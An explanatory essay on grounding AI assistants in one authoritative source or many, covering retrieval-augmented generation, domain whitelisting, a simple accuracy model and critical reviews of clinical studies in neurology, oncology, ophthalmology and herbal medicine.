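# Grounding AI Assistants in One Authoritative Source or in Many: Accuracy, Coverage and Updating

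## How grounding works and why one might restrict it to one source

Grounding means giving an AI assistant source text with each question and requiring it to answer from that text. The assistant's language model can state much of what it learned in training, but this model memory stops growing when training ends, and the model cannot reliably identify the source of a given fact. With grounding, a developer can replace the text when the facts change, and a reader can look it up.

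Developers have grounded assistants for doctors in treatment guidelines and assistants for citizens in official or vetted information. Someone has to decide which texts each assistant may use. If an assistant uses a single guideline, doctors can check its answers against that guideline, but it cannot answer questions the guideline doesn't cover. An assistant that searches the open web usually finds relevant material, but anyone may have written it.

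### From document to cited answer

The usual method of grounding is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software searches a document collection for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's prompt, the text it reads before answering. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into preparation before any question arrives and the steps that run for each question. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (Lewis, Thio and colleagues, 2025) provides a convenient example because it reports measurements for most of the steps. Its system answers from the UK clinical guidelines written by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE).

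NICE's guidelines average about 9,600 words, so the developers began preparation by splitting 300 of them into 10,195 passages. They split at headings first, then divided any passage longer than 600 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and merged any shorter than 200 tokens with a neighbour. Splitting every 500 words would have been simpler, but it can separate a recommendation from its exceptions.

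An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that works like coordinates for the passage's meaning. The best-performing model in the NICE tests uses 2,048 numbers per passage. The same model turns each question into a vector, and the software compares it with every passage's vector by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. All the vectors have length one, so a larger sum means a closer match. A question about dissolving a deep vein clot through a catheter scores 0.95 against the NICE passage on that treatment, and 0.15 against a passage on hormone replacement therapy.

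Searching by meaning handles paraphrase well but is weaker on exact terms such as identifiers and proper names. Keyword search has the opposite strengths, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many systems therefore store both kinds of index. The standard keyword method, BM25, scores a passage on the words it shares with the question, giving rare words more weight and correcting for the passage's length.

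The NICE system combines the results of the two searches using only their ranks. Each search gives a passage a score equal to a weight divided by (k + rank), where k is a constant, and the system adds the two scores. With weights of 1 and k at 60, a passage ranked second in both searches scores 2/62, or 0.032, which is higher than the 1/61 + 1/100, or 0.026, for a passage ranked first in one and fortieth in the other. A reranker, a slower model that processes the question and a passage together, then reorders the top fifteen passages.

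Lewis and colleagues tested this on 7,901 questions. Keyword search alone ranked the right passage first for 48% of them, and vector search alone for 72%. Combining the two did not improve on vector search (70%), but the reranker raised the figure to 81%, and the right passage was in the top ten for 99.1% of questions. These results probably overstate how well the system would do in real use, because a language model wrote each test question from the passage that answers it. Every question therefore had an answer in the collection and may well have reused the passage's wording.

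Next the software fills the prompt. In the NICE system, the prompt contains the question, the top ten passages, and standing instructions to use only those passages and to abstain, which means telling the user if they contain no relevant guidance. Lewis and colleagues did not test in any depth how reliably their system abstains, and the arithmetic below suggests that this can matter a good deal.

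The answer should come with citations, and some developers enforce them. The pipeline in *AquiLLM* (2026) accepts a reference only if it points to a passage that the search returned. This excludes invented references, but it doesn't establish that the passage produced the answer, because the model may have learned the answer in training and attached a source afterwards. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, found that for up to 57% of citations, the model had not relied on the cited document. This matters little to a reader who only wants to check whether a passage supports a claim, but a lot to an operator who replaces an old passage and expects the answers to change.

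Newer assistants can run these steps in a loop. OpenAI's *Web search* documentation suggests a reasoning model for questions that need several sources, because such a model can refine its searches as it reads the results. Even then, in the systems that Tang and colleagues examined, the model chooses what to look for within material that people selected beforehand.

### Which sources to allow

From narrowest to widest, the options run roughly like this:

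- One document, such as a single clinical guideline in a single edition.
- The documents of one publisher, such as NICE's 300 guidelines.
- Named websites. This is whitelisting: the assistant searches the web but can retrieve only from sites on a list. Anthropic's *Web search tool* has a setting for it, "allowed_domains", and Google Cloud's *Google Search tool* accepts up to 20 preferred domains.
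- A curated literature. OpenEvidence, an assistant for health professionals, searches an index of peer-reviewed biomedical publications.
- The open web.

Single-source grounding means grounding in one document or one publisher, even if the developer does this by whitelisting that publisher's sites. Grounding in anything wider is multi-source grounding.

A whitelist needs to filter the search itself, because telling the model in the prompt which domains to trust has much less effect. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) studied Evrópuvefurinn, a University of Iceland service that answers the public's questions about the European Union. With a list of trusted domains in the prompt of the service's web-searching mode, 21% of the model's citations went to those domains, compared with 12% without the list.

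### The case for one source

Anyone who restricts an assistant to one source knows in advance who wrote the text and which edition the assistant reads, which isn't possible with the open web. Einarsson and colleagues had the Icelandic service answer 287 questions twice, once from about 670 of its own vetted articles and once by web search. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed most of the answers. In 35% of the web answers they read (65 of 187), a reviewer objected to at least one cited source, usually as untrustworthy. The problem was hard to see from the answer alone, because these answers addressed the question and kept to its scope about as often as the rest.

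Restricting a model to one source also spares it from having to rank conflicting sources. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that ordinary RAG treats all retrieved documents as equally valid, wherever they come from. The model may still prefer some sources to others, and Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) measured such preferences in *Whose Facts Win?*. They gave 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) pairs of conflicting statements about fictional people, places and products, each with an invented source. The models mostly favoured government agencies over newspapers and newspapers over private individuals. But repeating the claim from the less credible source, which is easy to do on the web, could reverse the preference. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models still usually chose one of the statements,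 although they had too little information to settle the conflict.

A single source also makes answers easier to check. A doctor who doubts an answer can read the relevant section of the guideline without first judging whether an unfamiliar website is reliable. Under US law, software that supports clinical decisions is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if it meets several criteria. One is that the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

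Using one source also makes it clearer who is responsible for an error. When an answer is wrong, either the publisher's text was wrong or the assistant failed to find it or misread it, and different people must fix each fault. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026) sorts errors into retrieval failures, reasoning failures and hallucinations. That sort of diagnosis is practical only when someone knows which passage the search should have returned.

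Direct evidence that restriction can help comes from *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (Masanneck, Epping and colleagues, 2025), which reports gains of 8 to 18 percentage points in correct answers to neurology questions.

### The case against it

The obvious drawback of using a single source is gaps in coverage. In the Icelandic study, web answers addressed the question in 91.5% of the reviewers' evaluations, compared with only 48.5% for answers from the service's own articles. Most of the failures were abstentions. Experts had written those articles between 2011 and 2013 and nobody had updated them, while the questions concerned a referendum planned for August 2026, so this is about as hard a test as a curated source could face. A well-kept source should do better, but no publisher anticipates every question, and Lewis and colleagues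 concede that one set of guidelines may not be enough in clinical practice.

An answer can also look complete but leave out relevant information. If two documents bear on a question and the search finds only one, the answer may match that document perfectly and still omit half of what the reader needs. According to *Re:CAP* (2026), popular evaluation tools do not detect this omission. Such omissions can happen with any collection, but a reader who believes a single source is exhaustive has less reason to look elsewhere.

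Delay is another problem. Publishers revise on their own schedule, and the assistant keeps repeating the old advice until they do. It may do so for longer if the operator is still using an edition that the publisher has replaced.

The deeper objection is that the assistant depends on one authority. Lewis and colleagues say that if a NICE guideline contains an error, their system will faithfully present it to the user. An assistant that reads several sources might at least find a disagreement, but with one source the reader gets one side of a dispute and may never learn that there is another. Einarsson and colleagues raise a political version of this worry. They argue that an approved list concentrates editorial power in whoever maintains it, which they think is an uncomfortable position for a public body.

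How much the gaps matter depends on how harmful it is to leave a question unanswered. Einarsson and colleagues regard an honest "I cannot answer that from my sources" as close to what one wants from a public service. They also found that, among the questions each mode did answer, reviewers judged 89% of the answers from vetted articles and 85% of the web answers factually accurate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the two modes answered different sets of questions, and the ones the old articles covered may have been easier.

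### Fidelity and correctness

A grounded answer can fail in fidelity or in correctness. Fidelity is how exactly the answer reproduces the content of its source. Correctness is whether the answer is right by the best current knowledge, whatever the source contains. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) draws a similar line between faithfulness errors, which involve the supplied text or instructions, and factuality errors, which conflict with verifiable facts about the world.

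In the clot example, the user asks whether to consider catheter treatment for someone who has had symptoms for a month. The NICE passage recommends considering it for people who have had symptoms for less than 14 days and who meet some further conditions. The answer "No, this patient falls outside the recommendation" is faithful to the passage, while "Yes, consider it" is unfaithful even if it cites the right passage. But if new trials had shown that the treatment works up to six weeks after symptoms begin, and NICE had not yet revised the text, the faithful answer would be incorrect and the unfaithful one would be correct by chance.

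Researchers often measure guideline adherence, or how well an answer agrees with a guideline's recommendations, and treat it as a stand-in for correctness. This is reasonable while the guideline is sound and current. Fidelity scores need similar care. Lewis and colleagues report that OpenAI's o4-mini scored 99.5% for fidelity with the NICE passages in its prompt and 34.8% without them. The lower score means that much of what the model wrote had no support in passages it had never seen. Some of it may well have been true, so the score should not be read as a measure of accuracy. The fidelity measure also does not penalise omissions, so a high score does not show that an answer is complete. Seven clinicians who read o4-mini's grounded answers judged an average of 3 in 70 unsafe, mostly because they left out details such as the full criteria for a cancer screening.

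### A simple model

A restricted assistant gives a right answer from its source only if four things hold:

- c, coverage: the source contains an answer to the question.
- r, retrieval: the search finds the right passage, given that there is one.
- f, fidelity: the answer reproduces the passage accurately, given that the search found it.
- v, validity: the passage is still right by current knowledge.

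The chance of a right answer from the source is then c × r × f × v. Von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026) use a similar model in *The RAT*. They multiply the chance that retrieval succeeds, the chance that the system abstains given the outcome of retrieval, and the chance that an answer is right given both. They do not separate coverage from retrieval or fidelity from validity. Those distinctions matter here because different people are responsible for each.

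As an example with invented numbers, suppose the system receives 1,000 questions, and c is 0.75, r is 0.90, f is 0.97 and v is 0.96. The search finds the right passage for 1,000 × 0.75 × 0.90 = 675 questions. Of those answers, 675 × 0.97 × 0.96, or about 629, are right and 46 are wrong. Suppose the system abstains on 90% of the other 325 questions and answers the remaining 32 or 33 from model memory, with 60% of them right. That adds about 20 right answers and 13 wrong ones. Overall, the restricted system gives about 648 right answers and 59 wrong ones, and abstains on roughly 292 questions.

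An open-web system that answers 980 of the questions and gets 82% of them right would give about 804 right answers and 176 wrong ones, which is 156 more right and 117 more wrong than the restricted system. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −k and an abstention scores 0, the restricted system scores higher when 117k is greater than 156, that is, when k exceeds about 1.3. The penalty should surely be higher than that for a wrong drug dose, but perhaps not for a wrong library opening time.

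The open-web system gives about 272 more answers than the restricted one, and on balance 57% of those extra answers are right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes scoring tests so that a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Under that rule, answering raises the expected score only when confidence in the answer exceeds t. If t is 0.57, the penalty for a wrong answer is 1.3 points.

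Different assumptions move the break-even cost a long way:

| Change to the example | Restricted: right / wrong | Open web: right / wrong | Break-even cost of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 648 / 59 | 804 / 176 | 1.3 |
| Coverage 0.50 | 452 / 53 | 804 / 176 | 2.8 |
| Validity 0.85 | 576 / 131 | 804 / 176 | 5.1 |
| Abstains 50% of the time, memory 40% right | 694 / 144 | 804 / 176 | 3.4 |
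| Open-web answers 90% right | 648 / 59 | 882 / 98 | 6.1 |
| Open-web answers 75% right | 648 / 59 | 735 / 245 | 0.5 |

The accuracy of the open-web system probably matters most, and it is also the most likely to change as models improve. Among the properties of the source, validity deserves more attention than its small role in the formula suggests, because an outdated passage turns a right answer into a wrong one, while a missing passage mostly leads the assistant to abstain.

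The assumed 90% abstention rate is optimistic for some models. von Däniken and colleagues tested three small open models, which abstained between 3% and 57% of the time when retrieval failed. The Icelandic service, which runs on Google's larger Gemini models, did better, and 87% of its answers from vetted articles that did not address the question carried a disclaimer that the material was insufficient. In the example, poor abstention does little damage as long as 60% of the model's answers from memory are right. Roughly halving the share of answers withheld, to about 50%, then lowers the break-even cost slightly, to 1.2, because answers from memory are more accurate than the open web's extra answers, of which 57% are right. Poor abstention does more damage when answers from memory are less accurate. On a test of real Google queries, the same three small models were right in only 16% to 29%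 of the answers they gave after retrieval had failed.

Assigning no penalty to an abstention is also debatable, because someone who gets no answer has to look elsewhere and may end up on a worse website than the assistant would have chosen. If the penalty for each abstention is a fifth of the value of a right answer, the break-even penalty rises to 1.8.

Finally, the example assumes that a wrong answer from either system does the same harm. If the single source is easy to check, and checking halves the harm from the restricted system's errors, the break-even cost falls to about 1.1. If people trust an official-looking answer so much that the restricted system's errors do twice the harm, the break-even cost rises to 2.7.

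## Neurology questions answered from the open web or from one society's sites

Neurologists at University Hospital Düsseldorf measured how an assistant's accuracy changes when the same model searches only the websites of the American Academy of Neurology (AAN) instead of the open web. They wrote their questions from AAN guidelines. The experiment isolates the effect of whitelisting well, because nothing else changed between the two conditions. It also favors the restricted assistant, because the permitted sites contain the answers.

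### Supplied guidelines against web search

Masanneck, Meuth and Pawlitzki (2025) wrote the questions for an earlier study, *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*. They picked five clinically relevant points from each of 13 AAN guidelines published after 1 May 2019. For each point they wrote one factual question and one about a hypothetical patient, 130 in total. They put each question four times to seven models without access to outside sources and to two systems that could look things up.

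GPT-4o was the best of the seven, with 60% of its answers correct, 12% wrong and the rest containing smaller faults. When the team gave GPT-4o a searchable database of the 13 guidelines, it got 87% right and 4% wrong. The other system, a version of Llama 3.1 that searched the web, got 67% right and 11% wrong, which was not significantly better than GPT-4o without documents.

Some of the document system's 20-point lead over the web system may be due to GPT-4o, since the two systems ran on different models. Masanneck and colleagues also acknowledge that the comparison may favour the document system, because its database held exactly the guidelines behind the questions. The web system fabricated a source in 1 of its 520 answers, compared with 71 for the document system. The web system also did better on newer guidelines than on older ones, while GPT-4o on its own tended to do worse.

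All the models had instructions to answer from trusted guidelines such as the AAN's, but the web system's errors still depended heavily on which pages it found. The team suggested whitelisting as a remedy.

### The whitelisting experiment

In March 2025, Masanneck and colleagues tested three models from Perplexity, a company that sells AI web search. Sonar is the basic model, Sonar-Pro can read more sources, and Sonar-Reasoning-Pro works through intermediate steps before it answers. Each model answered the 130 questions four times from the open web and four times with Perplexity's domain filter set to aan.com, the society's website, and neurology.org, the site for its journals. The filter restricts the search itself, so the filtered runs are single-source grounding in one publisher.

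For comparison, OpenEvidence, the assistant that searches biomedical literature, answered the same questions, bringing the total to 3,640 answers. Two neurologists rated each answer without knowing which system had produced it, and a third settled disagreements. Correct answers scored 2 and could include minor reasoning errors if the recommendation was accurate. Inaccurate answers, which had small errors or omissions that could mislead, scored 1. Wrong answers, which missed the question, left out a great deal or could cause harm, scored 0. The two raters agreed well (a kappa of 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

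| Model | Correct, open web | Correct, AAN sites only | Change in average score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60.4% | 78.1% | +0.23 (0.12 to 0.34) |
| Sonar-Pro | 79.8% | 87.7% | +0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81.2% | 89.0% | +0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |

OpenEvidence got 82.5% right, between the open-web and whitelisted scores of the two stronger models. It returned the same answer each time someone repeated a question, probably from a cache, so its score rests on about 130 separate answers rather than 520.

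The average scores also show how the share of wrong answers changed. Because answers were scored 0 (wrong), 1 (inaccurate) or 2 (correct), the average equals 1 plus the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. Sonar's average rose by 0.23 and its share of correct answers by 0.18, so its share of wrong answers must have fallen by about 0.05, from 11.7% to between 6% and 7%. The paper describes the fall as a third, which is slightly less. For each of the stronger models, the average and the share of correct answers both rose by 0.08, so the share of wrong answers barely changed, and nearly all of the gain came from inaccurate answers that became correct.

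Whitelisting also seems to have made the answers more consistent. Sonar on the open web received different ratings on different runs for almost a third of the questions, compared with about 13% for whitelisted Sonar-Pro. The paper reports that whitelisting halved the variability, but these two figures come from different models. They are also printed as fractions of 120 questions, although the test had 130.

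### Why the weakest model gained most

Sonar and Sonar-Pro ran on the same underlying model, Llama 3.3 70B, but Sonar-Pro could take in 200,000 tokens of text instead of 128,000, and therefore more sources. Sonar is thus the weaker of the two mostly because it reads less. Sonar got 78% right when limited to AAN sites, and Sonar-Pro got 80% right on the open web, which suggests that reading better pages helped about as much as reading more pages. This makes sense if the main danger is a misleading page, because an assistant that reads only a few pages has little to compare it with.

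When a Sonar answer cited at least one nonprofessional source, such as a news site, a blog or a general health portal, its odds of a higher rating were half as high (odds ratio 0.50). When it cited an AAN page or journal, its odds were about twice as high (2.18). If an answer started with a 60% chance of being correct, those ratios would change that chance to 43% and 77%, respectively. Sonar-Pro also did better when it cited the AAN (odds ratio 6.85), but nonprofessional sources had no significant effect on its ratings. Neither kind of source made a significant difference for Sonar-Reasoning-Pro.

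These are only associations. An obscure question may be hard to answer and also hard to look up on the AAN's site, in which case the search turns up blogs and the answer is poor for both reasons. The comparison between open and whitelisted search doesn't have this problem, since every question went through both kinds of search.

Sonar also had more answers to correct. Whitelisting reduced the number of answers that were not fully correct by 45% for Sonar, 39% for Sonar-Pro and 42% for Sonar-Reasoning-Pro, so by this measure the three models benefited about equally. Unlike the other two, Sonar improved partly by giving fewer outright wrong answers.

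The stronger models' wrong answers probably persisted because they had little to do with bad websites. If a model misses a dose or a threshold because it read a summary of a guideline, reading the guideline itself can turn an inaccurate answer into a correct one. But a model can also find the right guideline and misuse it, which a whitelist can do little to prevent. In the earlier study, Masanneck and colleagues saw a system retrieve the right document but leave out that the recommended treatment was off-label. Another answer included the statement that the guideline "looks good" but never addressed the question.

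The results on case questions fit this explanation. All the Perplexity models did better on factual questions than on questions about hypothetical patients, with odds ratios from 1.95 for whitelisted Sonar to 4.28 for Sonar-Reasoning-Pro on the open web. A patient's story shares fewer words with the guideline than a factual question does, so the right passage is harder to find, and the model then has to work out how the recommendation applies. OpenEvidence showed no clear difference between the two kinds of question (odds ratio 1.44, 95% interval 0.92 to 2.27).

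### Grading a system against its own source

The most serious reason to doubt the result is that the raters judged answers by AAN guidelines, while the restricted models could read only AAN sites. Whitelisting removed bad pages from the search, but it also removed good pages that disagreed with the AAN. If a European guideline recommends a different treatment for sound reasons, an open-web assistant that follows it may lose marks, whereas the restricted assistant's search would not return that guideline.

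In the simple model of a restricted assistant, writing the questions from the permitted source sets coverage to 1, because every question has an answer there, and validity to 1, because the source is right by definition. The test then measures only retrieval and fidelity. This is useful, but it leaves out the two main drawbacks of relying on one source, which are that the source may lack an answer or may be wrong.

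The first omission could change which assistant does better. Suppose the restricted assistant gets no right answers on questions its source doesn't cover, while the open-web assistant does as well on those as on the rest. Sonar-Reasoning-Pro then gives more right answers with whitelisting only if the AAN's sites cover at least 91% of the questions (81.2 divided by 89.0). For Sonar the threshold is 77%. Counting only right answers understates the restricted assistant's value, since an abstention is usually better than an error, but fairly small gaps in coverage could still cancel a gain of 8 points.

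It is unclear how well the AAN's sites would cover a neurologist's actual questions. Only 13 guidelines from about five years were recent and detailed enough for the study, but the society's journals publish much besides guidelines, so the permitted sites cover far more than those 13 topics. Masanneck and colleagues also propose having a model first pick the permitted sites for each question.

They acknowledge the answer-key problem, which they call "domain-source coupling", and offer three replies. They had partly paraphrased the guidelines when writing the questions, so a model could not succeed by matching wording. The whitelisted models scored below the maximum. OpenEvidence, which probably had AAN papers among much other literature, performed about as well. This suggests to them that it matters whether the sources are authoritative, not which society they come from.

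I don't think the first two replies go far, and the third may count against them.

 

Paraphrasing hides the wording of the answer key but leaves its content on the permitted sites. A score of 89% shows that the models sometimes failed to find or use the answer, which could happen even when the answer key is available. OpenEvidence scored 82.5%, closer to the two stronger Perplexity models' scores on the open web (80% and 81%) than to their scores on AAN sites (88% and 89%). This comparison can't settle whether professional literature in general added little and the AAN's own pages supplied the rest of the improvement, because the differences between OpenEvidence and the whitelisted models were not statistically significant and OpenEvidence runs on an undisclosed model.

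Kirschner, Epping and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the First CE‐Marked LLM‐Based Chatbot for Evidence‐Based Neurology*, have since given the same test to a second curated product, Prof. Valmed. It is certified as a medical device in the European Union and searches its own database of guidelines, regulators' documents and studies. It answered 76% of the questions correctly and 7% wrongly, and refused three questions, all about diagnosing brain death. It did as well as whitelisted Sonar and significantly worse than whitelisted Sonar-Reasoning-Pro.

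This is a partial test of whether the source has to match the answer key, because Prof. Valmed could use other societies' guidelines. It retrieved AAN guidelines more often than not. Answers that cited them did somewhat better, with an odds ratio of 1.65, but the 95% interval of 0.66 to 4.12 is compatible with a large advantage or none. The questions had also been public for three months when Kirschner and colleagues ran the test, so the product's model may have been trained on them.

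Masanneck and colleagues propose a more informative experiment that would keep the AAN questions but whitelist European neurology guidelines. It would be even better to write questions from both societies' guidelines and test each set with each society's sites. If whitelisting helps because the sources are authoritative, both whitelists should beat the open web on both sets of questions. If it helps because the sources contain the answer key, each whitelist should beat the open web only on its own society's questions. The raters would have to record disagreement with the AAN separately from medical error, since both societies' advice may be defensible.

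The original result is still useful, since a neurologist in the United States may want to know precisely what the AAN recommends, and agreement with the AAN is the right measure for that purpose. Whitelisting clearly helps an assistant find and report one society's advice, but whether it leads to better neurological advice in general remains open.

### Newer models

The Perplexity models are from early 2025. Better models might gain less from being restricted to one society's sites, because they may already have learned the guideline or be better at recognising a poor source.

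Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*. They asked five models 50 questions about the German guideline on cancer of the oral cavity, with and without passages from that guideline. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, scored the answers for accuracy from 1 to 5. Without the passages, the models relied on memory rather than web search, so the comparison measures the value of having the source at all.

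The score of the weakest model, Mistral Small 3.2, rose from 3.40 to 4.34. GPT-5's rose only from 4.18 to 4.48, a gain that was not statistically significant. But GPT-5 had less room to improve, and on 25 further questions it gained a statistically significant 0.64 points. DeepSeek-V3.2, the other strong model, gained 1.24 points on those questions, the same as Mistral. So whether strong models gain little seems to depend a good deal on the questions.

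Hallucination rates also fell in every model with the guideline, from 28% to 4% for GPT-5 and from 42% to 4% across all five models. The judge flagged an answer for hallucination if it made up specifics or contradicted the reference answer or established knowledge. The reference answers came from the guideline, so this measure has the same problem as the answer key. Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge this and claim no credit for showing that "a model supplied with the target guideline scores higher on that guideline".

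They also found that blinding is hard. Their expert raters could tell which answers had used the guideline 98.5% of the time, even with the citations removed. The Düsseldorf raters had a harder job telling answers apart, since all the Perplexity answers drew on web pages. But they had written the questions and knew the AAN's recommendations, so they may sometimes have recognised a whitelisted answer.

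An ophthalmology study avoids the answer-key problem because its questions did not come from the guidelines it supplied. Chen, Cui and Cao (2026), in *Guideline-grounded retrieval-augmented generation for ophthalmic clinical decision support*, built a multi-source system that searches a curated collection of 305 eye-care guidelines from many publishers. They compared it with three OpenAI models that had no guidelines, using 78 prompts from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI released with scoring criteria written by doctors.

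| Score (0 to 1) | Guideline system | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all 78 prompts | 0.627 | 0.632 | 0.569 | 0.634 |
| Following instructions, all 78 | 0.347 | 0.519 | 0.567 | 0.475 |
| Overall, all 78 | 0.552 | 0.556 | 0.548 | 0.586 |
| Accuracy, 16 hard prompts | 0.658 | 0.596 | 0.572 | 0.529 |

Across all the prompts, the guideline system was about as accurate as GPT-5.4 but clearly worse at following instructions. On the hard prompts, it was more accurate than all three other models. But there were only 16 hard prompts, and GPT-5.4 scored below the two older models on them, which suggests the ranking is unstable.

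Measuring what the guidelines contributed would require comparing the system with the same model without them. Chen and colleagues do not name the model that writes the system's answers. They mention GPT-5.2 only as the filter that decides whether a retrieved page is relevant. If GPT-5.2 also wrote the answers, the guidelines made no difference to accuracy over the full set and may have helped on the hard prompts. If a weaker model wrote the answers, the guidelines may have raised it to the level of GPT-5.4, which would be a much better result.

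The paper also gives two figures for the full system's accuracy, 0.627 in one place and 0.619 in another. The higher figure matches the one listed for a variant without the router, the component that decides whether a question needs the guidelines, so someone may have copied it from the wrong row. The difference is too small to change the comparison with GPT-5.4.

The system is also less grounded than its name suggests. It splits a complex question into as many as three parts and answers a part from the model's memory if it finds no relevant page. In the authors' worked example, it did this for two of the three parts. This reduces any benefit from the guidelines, and the splitting and merging could account for some of the trouble with instructions. But when the authors removed the router, so that every part went to the guidelines, accuracy on the hard prompts fell from 0.658 to 0.484, which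 they attribute to irrelevant pages.

These studies make it plausible that restricting sources adds less to accuracy as models improve, but none of them repeats the Perplexity comparison with a 2026 model. Vollmer and colleagues expect the accuracy benefit of retrieval to shrink and argue that the lasting benefit is being able to trace each recommendation to a particular version of a guideline. The Icelandic study gives some reason to think that better models won't choose better sources on their own. Einarsson and colleagues found that the assistant, though instructed to prefer authoritative sites, never cited RÚV, Iceland's national broadcaster and most widely used news source, in 287 web answers.

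## Cancer guidelines, the wider literature and systems that use both

On the neurology questions, OpenEvidence's literature search scored between open-web and whitelisted search. The systems differed in too many other ways for this result to show how much a literature search helps an assistant that lacks the relevant guideline. Oncologists have since made a closer comparison.

Cancer doctors in the United States mainly refer to the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of cancer centres. The guidelines set out, largely as flowcharts, which tests and treatments to consider for each cancer at each stage. OpenEvidence, an assistant that draws on the medical literature, had no access to them until April 2026, so for a while doctors could compare it with a general model that did.

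### Fifty gynecologic cancer cases

*Guideline-anchored retrieval-augmented generation outperforms baseline and literature-only configurations in gynecologic oncology* (Dukes, Yost and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-5 alone, GPT-5 with RAG over the NCCN guidelines, and OpenEvidence on 50 de-identified cases submitted in October and November 2025. Three gynecologic oncologists independently scored the answers using the modified Generative Performance Score, which adds a score for agreement with the guideline to a penalty for hallucination and runs from −1 to +1.

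| System | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with NCCN guidelines | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| OpenEvidence, without NCCN guidelines | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 alone | 0.65 | 0.31 |

With the guidelines, GPT-5's average distance from a perfect score fell by about half, from 0.35 to 0.17. Its lead over each of the other systems was statistically significant, but the difference between OpenEvidence and GPT-5 alone could easily be due to chance (P = 0.22).

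Only the comparison between the two versions of GPT-5 isolates the effect of a source, because OpenEvidence differs from them in both its model and its documents. If OpenEvidence's model would have scored 0.55 without documents, the literature added 0.15, almost as much as the guidelines added to GPT-5. If it would have scored 0.70, the literature added nothing. Testing a fourth system, GPT-5 with a literature search, would have allowed a direct comparison of the two sources. The scoring also favours whichever system has access to the guidelines, for the same reason as in the neurology test.

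The doctors who rated the answers did not agree very well. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the answers and not from the raters, was 0.49 for the total score and 0.30 for the hallucination penalty. Agreement was higher for readability and rationality, at 0.70. If those figures describe a single rater, averaging three raters would raise the correlation to about 0.74 for the total score and 0.56 for the hallucination penalty.

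Random disagreement among the raters makes a real difference harder to detect, so it can't explain the guideline system's lead. A bias shared by all three raters could explain it, for instance if they favored answers that sounded like NCCN guidelines. Because agreement on the hallucination penalty was low, any claim about hallucination depends on the less reliable part of the score.

The same group does make such a claim in a larger study, an abstract for the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO). Two oncologists scored three kinds of system on 216 written cases covering leukemia, breast cancer, gastrointestinal cancers, gynecologic cancers and metastases in the central nervous system. The NCCN system again had the highest average score and the smallest hallucination penalties. The risk varied greatly by disease. Answers about leukemia rarely contained dangerous fabrications, while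 answers about gynecologic cancers and central nervous system metastases often contained severe failures in fluent prose. In breast cancer, the worst cases mostly came from advice that did not fit the patient's biomarkers, the measurable features of a tumor that help predict which drugs will work.

In *AI in Oncology*, Loaiza-Bonilla, a co-founder of an oncology AI company, described a related gastrointestinal study that he co-authored, in which an NCCN-restricted system beat both GPT-4 alone and literature search. He drew a broad lesson from it: "AI in oncology isn't about bigger models. It's about better grounding." The comparison supports his claim about grounding better than his claim about model size, because it compared different sources and did not test a bigger model.

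The format of a source can matter as much as which source it is. *Implementing a context-augmented large language model to guide precision cancer medicine* reports tests on 234 pairings of a biomarker with a therapy. Models with no added data were right 54% to 69% of the time. With a database of such pairings as unstructured text, they were right 73% to 85% of the time, and with a structured version, 91% to 99%, so structuring the data helped about as much as adding it. Structuring mainly improved precision, the share of recommended therapies that were right, which rose from 49% to 80%. Turning NCCN's flowcharts into plain passages is likely to cause some loss, because a branch makes little sense without the conditions above it.

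### One hospital's database of herbs

Cancer patients often take herbs and supplements, some of which interact badly with treatment, and misinformation about them is common. This makes a vetted source appealing. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center (MSK) in New York maintains one, the About Herbs database, with 317 entries. Its app has only a keyword search, which works poorly for the complex questions doctors ask.

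In *Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation–Based Large Language Model*, Mao and colleagues (2026) built an assistant called AboutHerbsAI on 26 of those entries and compared it with nine general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that were available in April 2025. Each system answered five questions about each herb or supplement, covering topics such as safety, symptom relief and drug interactions, giving 1,300 answers in all. Three reviewers divided the entries among themselves and marked each answer true or false for correctness, completeness and conciseness, without knowing which system had written it.

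| Entries out of 26 with a positive rating | AboutHerbsAI | Best general model | Worst general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24 | 16 | 7 |
| Complete | 22 | 23 | 0 |
| Concise | 26 | 17 | 0 |

The gain in correctness is large and statistically significant, even compared with the best general models. The completeness scores are harder to interpret. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, gave complete answers for 23 entries, while the newer and stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so for one at most. This gap seems to reflect the settings, such as a limit on answer length, more than what the models knew. The scores are therefore weak evidence that answers drawn from a single source are just as complete.

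AboutHerbsAI performed slightly worse than the best models, which Mao and colleagues justify by the benefit of using an evidence-based database over "open internet sources". But the general models apparently answered from memory, so the study doesn't show how AboutHerbsAI compares with an assistant that searches the web. The questions also suited the database, because the team chose entries with extensive clinical data, about 8% of the total, and asked the kind of question those entries are meant to answer. A patient might ask about an herb that has no entry, or use informal language such as "hangover", which Mao and colleagues say could cause trouble. They also name the restriction to a curated database as an important limitation, especially when newer evidence has not yet been added.

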